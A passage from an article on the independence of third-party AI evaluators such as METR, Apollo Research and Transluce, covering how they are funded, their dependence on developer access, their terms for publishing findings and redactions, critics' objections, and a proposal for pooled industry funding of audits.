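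METR avoids this by refusing company money. It does accept free access and tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for use of their models, and spends them on evaluations, research and engineering, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) counts such credits as compensation, and by that definition METR is paid in kind. Tokens can't cover salaries, so they probably influence METR less than a fee would, but METR would otherwise have to buy some of them with donations.

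METR also needs developers' permission to evaluate their unreleased models. Of the 15 model evaluation reports it lists, 12 were done in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If OpenAI shut METR out after a harsh report, METR could still pay its staff, but it would lose access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

Donors can bring conflicts of interest too. Moskovitz and Tuna, the main funders behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", Tuna told Forbes India. A charity that depends on grants from people who own shares in AI labs has a weaker form of Apollo's conflict.

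#### The right to publish

The company currently has better publication terms than METR had in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

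Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

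Apollo's status as a company probably isn't why it got these terms. OpenAI was under much more pressure in November, after the Hugging Face attack and Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows that a charity won similar rights that month. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI declined, and it will give its unredacted findings to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most capable ones.

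The terms OpenAI published a year earlier were much stricter. Its sample contract required written approval before publication and made its own terms confidential, so an assessor who signed it couldn't freely tell readers how its work had been restricted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the new right to explain such restrictions "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the deal.

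Critics think all four groups conceded too much. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff and can choose which employees they talk to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

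These objections apply equally to the charities and the companies. They are more serious than a disputed redaction because an evaluator can't report a problem that nobody was allowed to mention.

#### What the legal form changes

Legal form matters most for ownership. OpenAI could make an offer for Apollo, as it reportedly considered doing for Goodfire, and Apollo's investors and staff would gain from a high price. Nobody can buy METR, because it has no shares, though a lab could still hire its staff. An evaluator that hopes to sell itself to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with all the labs. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell, but it stays independent only as long as its owners keep refusing.

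A charity's public tax return provides limited transparency, because it doesn't have to name the customers or donors behind the income. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, revealed only in December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of expert-level mathematics. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) describes the complaints that followed. Earlier disclosure would have dealt with most of the problem.

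Changing who pays an evaluator would do more for its independence than changing its legal form. The AI auditor AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six of the companies, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits at scale. If all developers paid into a fund and an outside body assigned the evaluators, no developer could punish a harsh report by hiring a different evaluator. Both charities and companies could do evaluations under this arrangement.

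Until such a fund exists, Apollo could remove much of the doubt by publishing the share of its income that comes from each developer it evaluates, extending its conflict-of-interest rules to Watcher sales, and promising to disclose any takeover offer from a company whose models it has tested.
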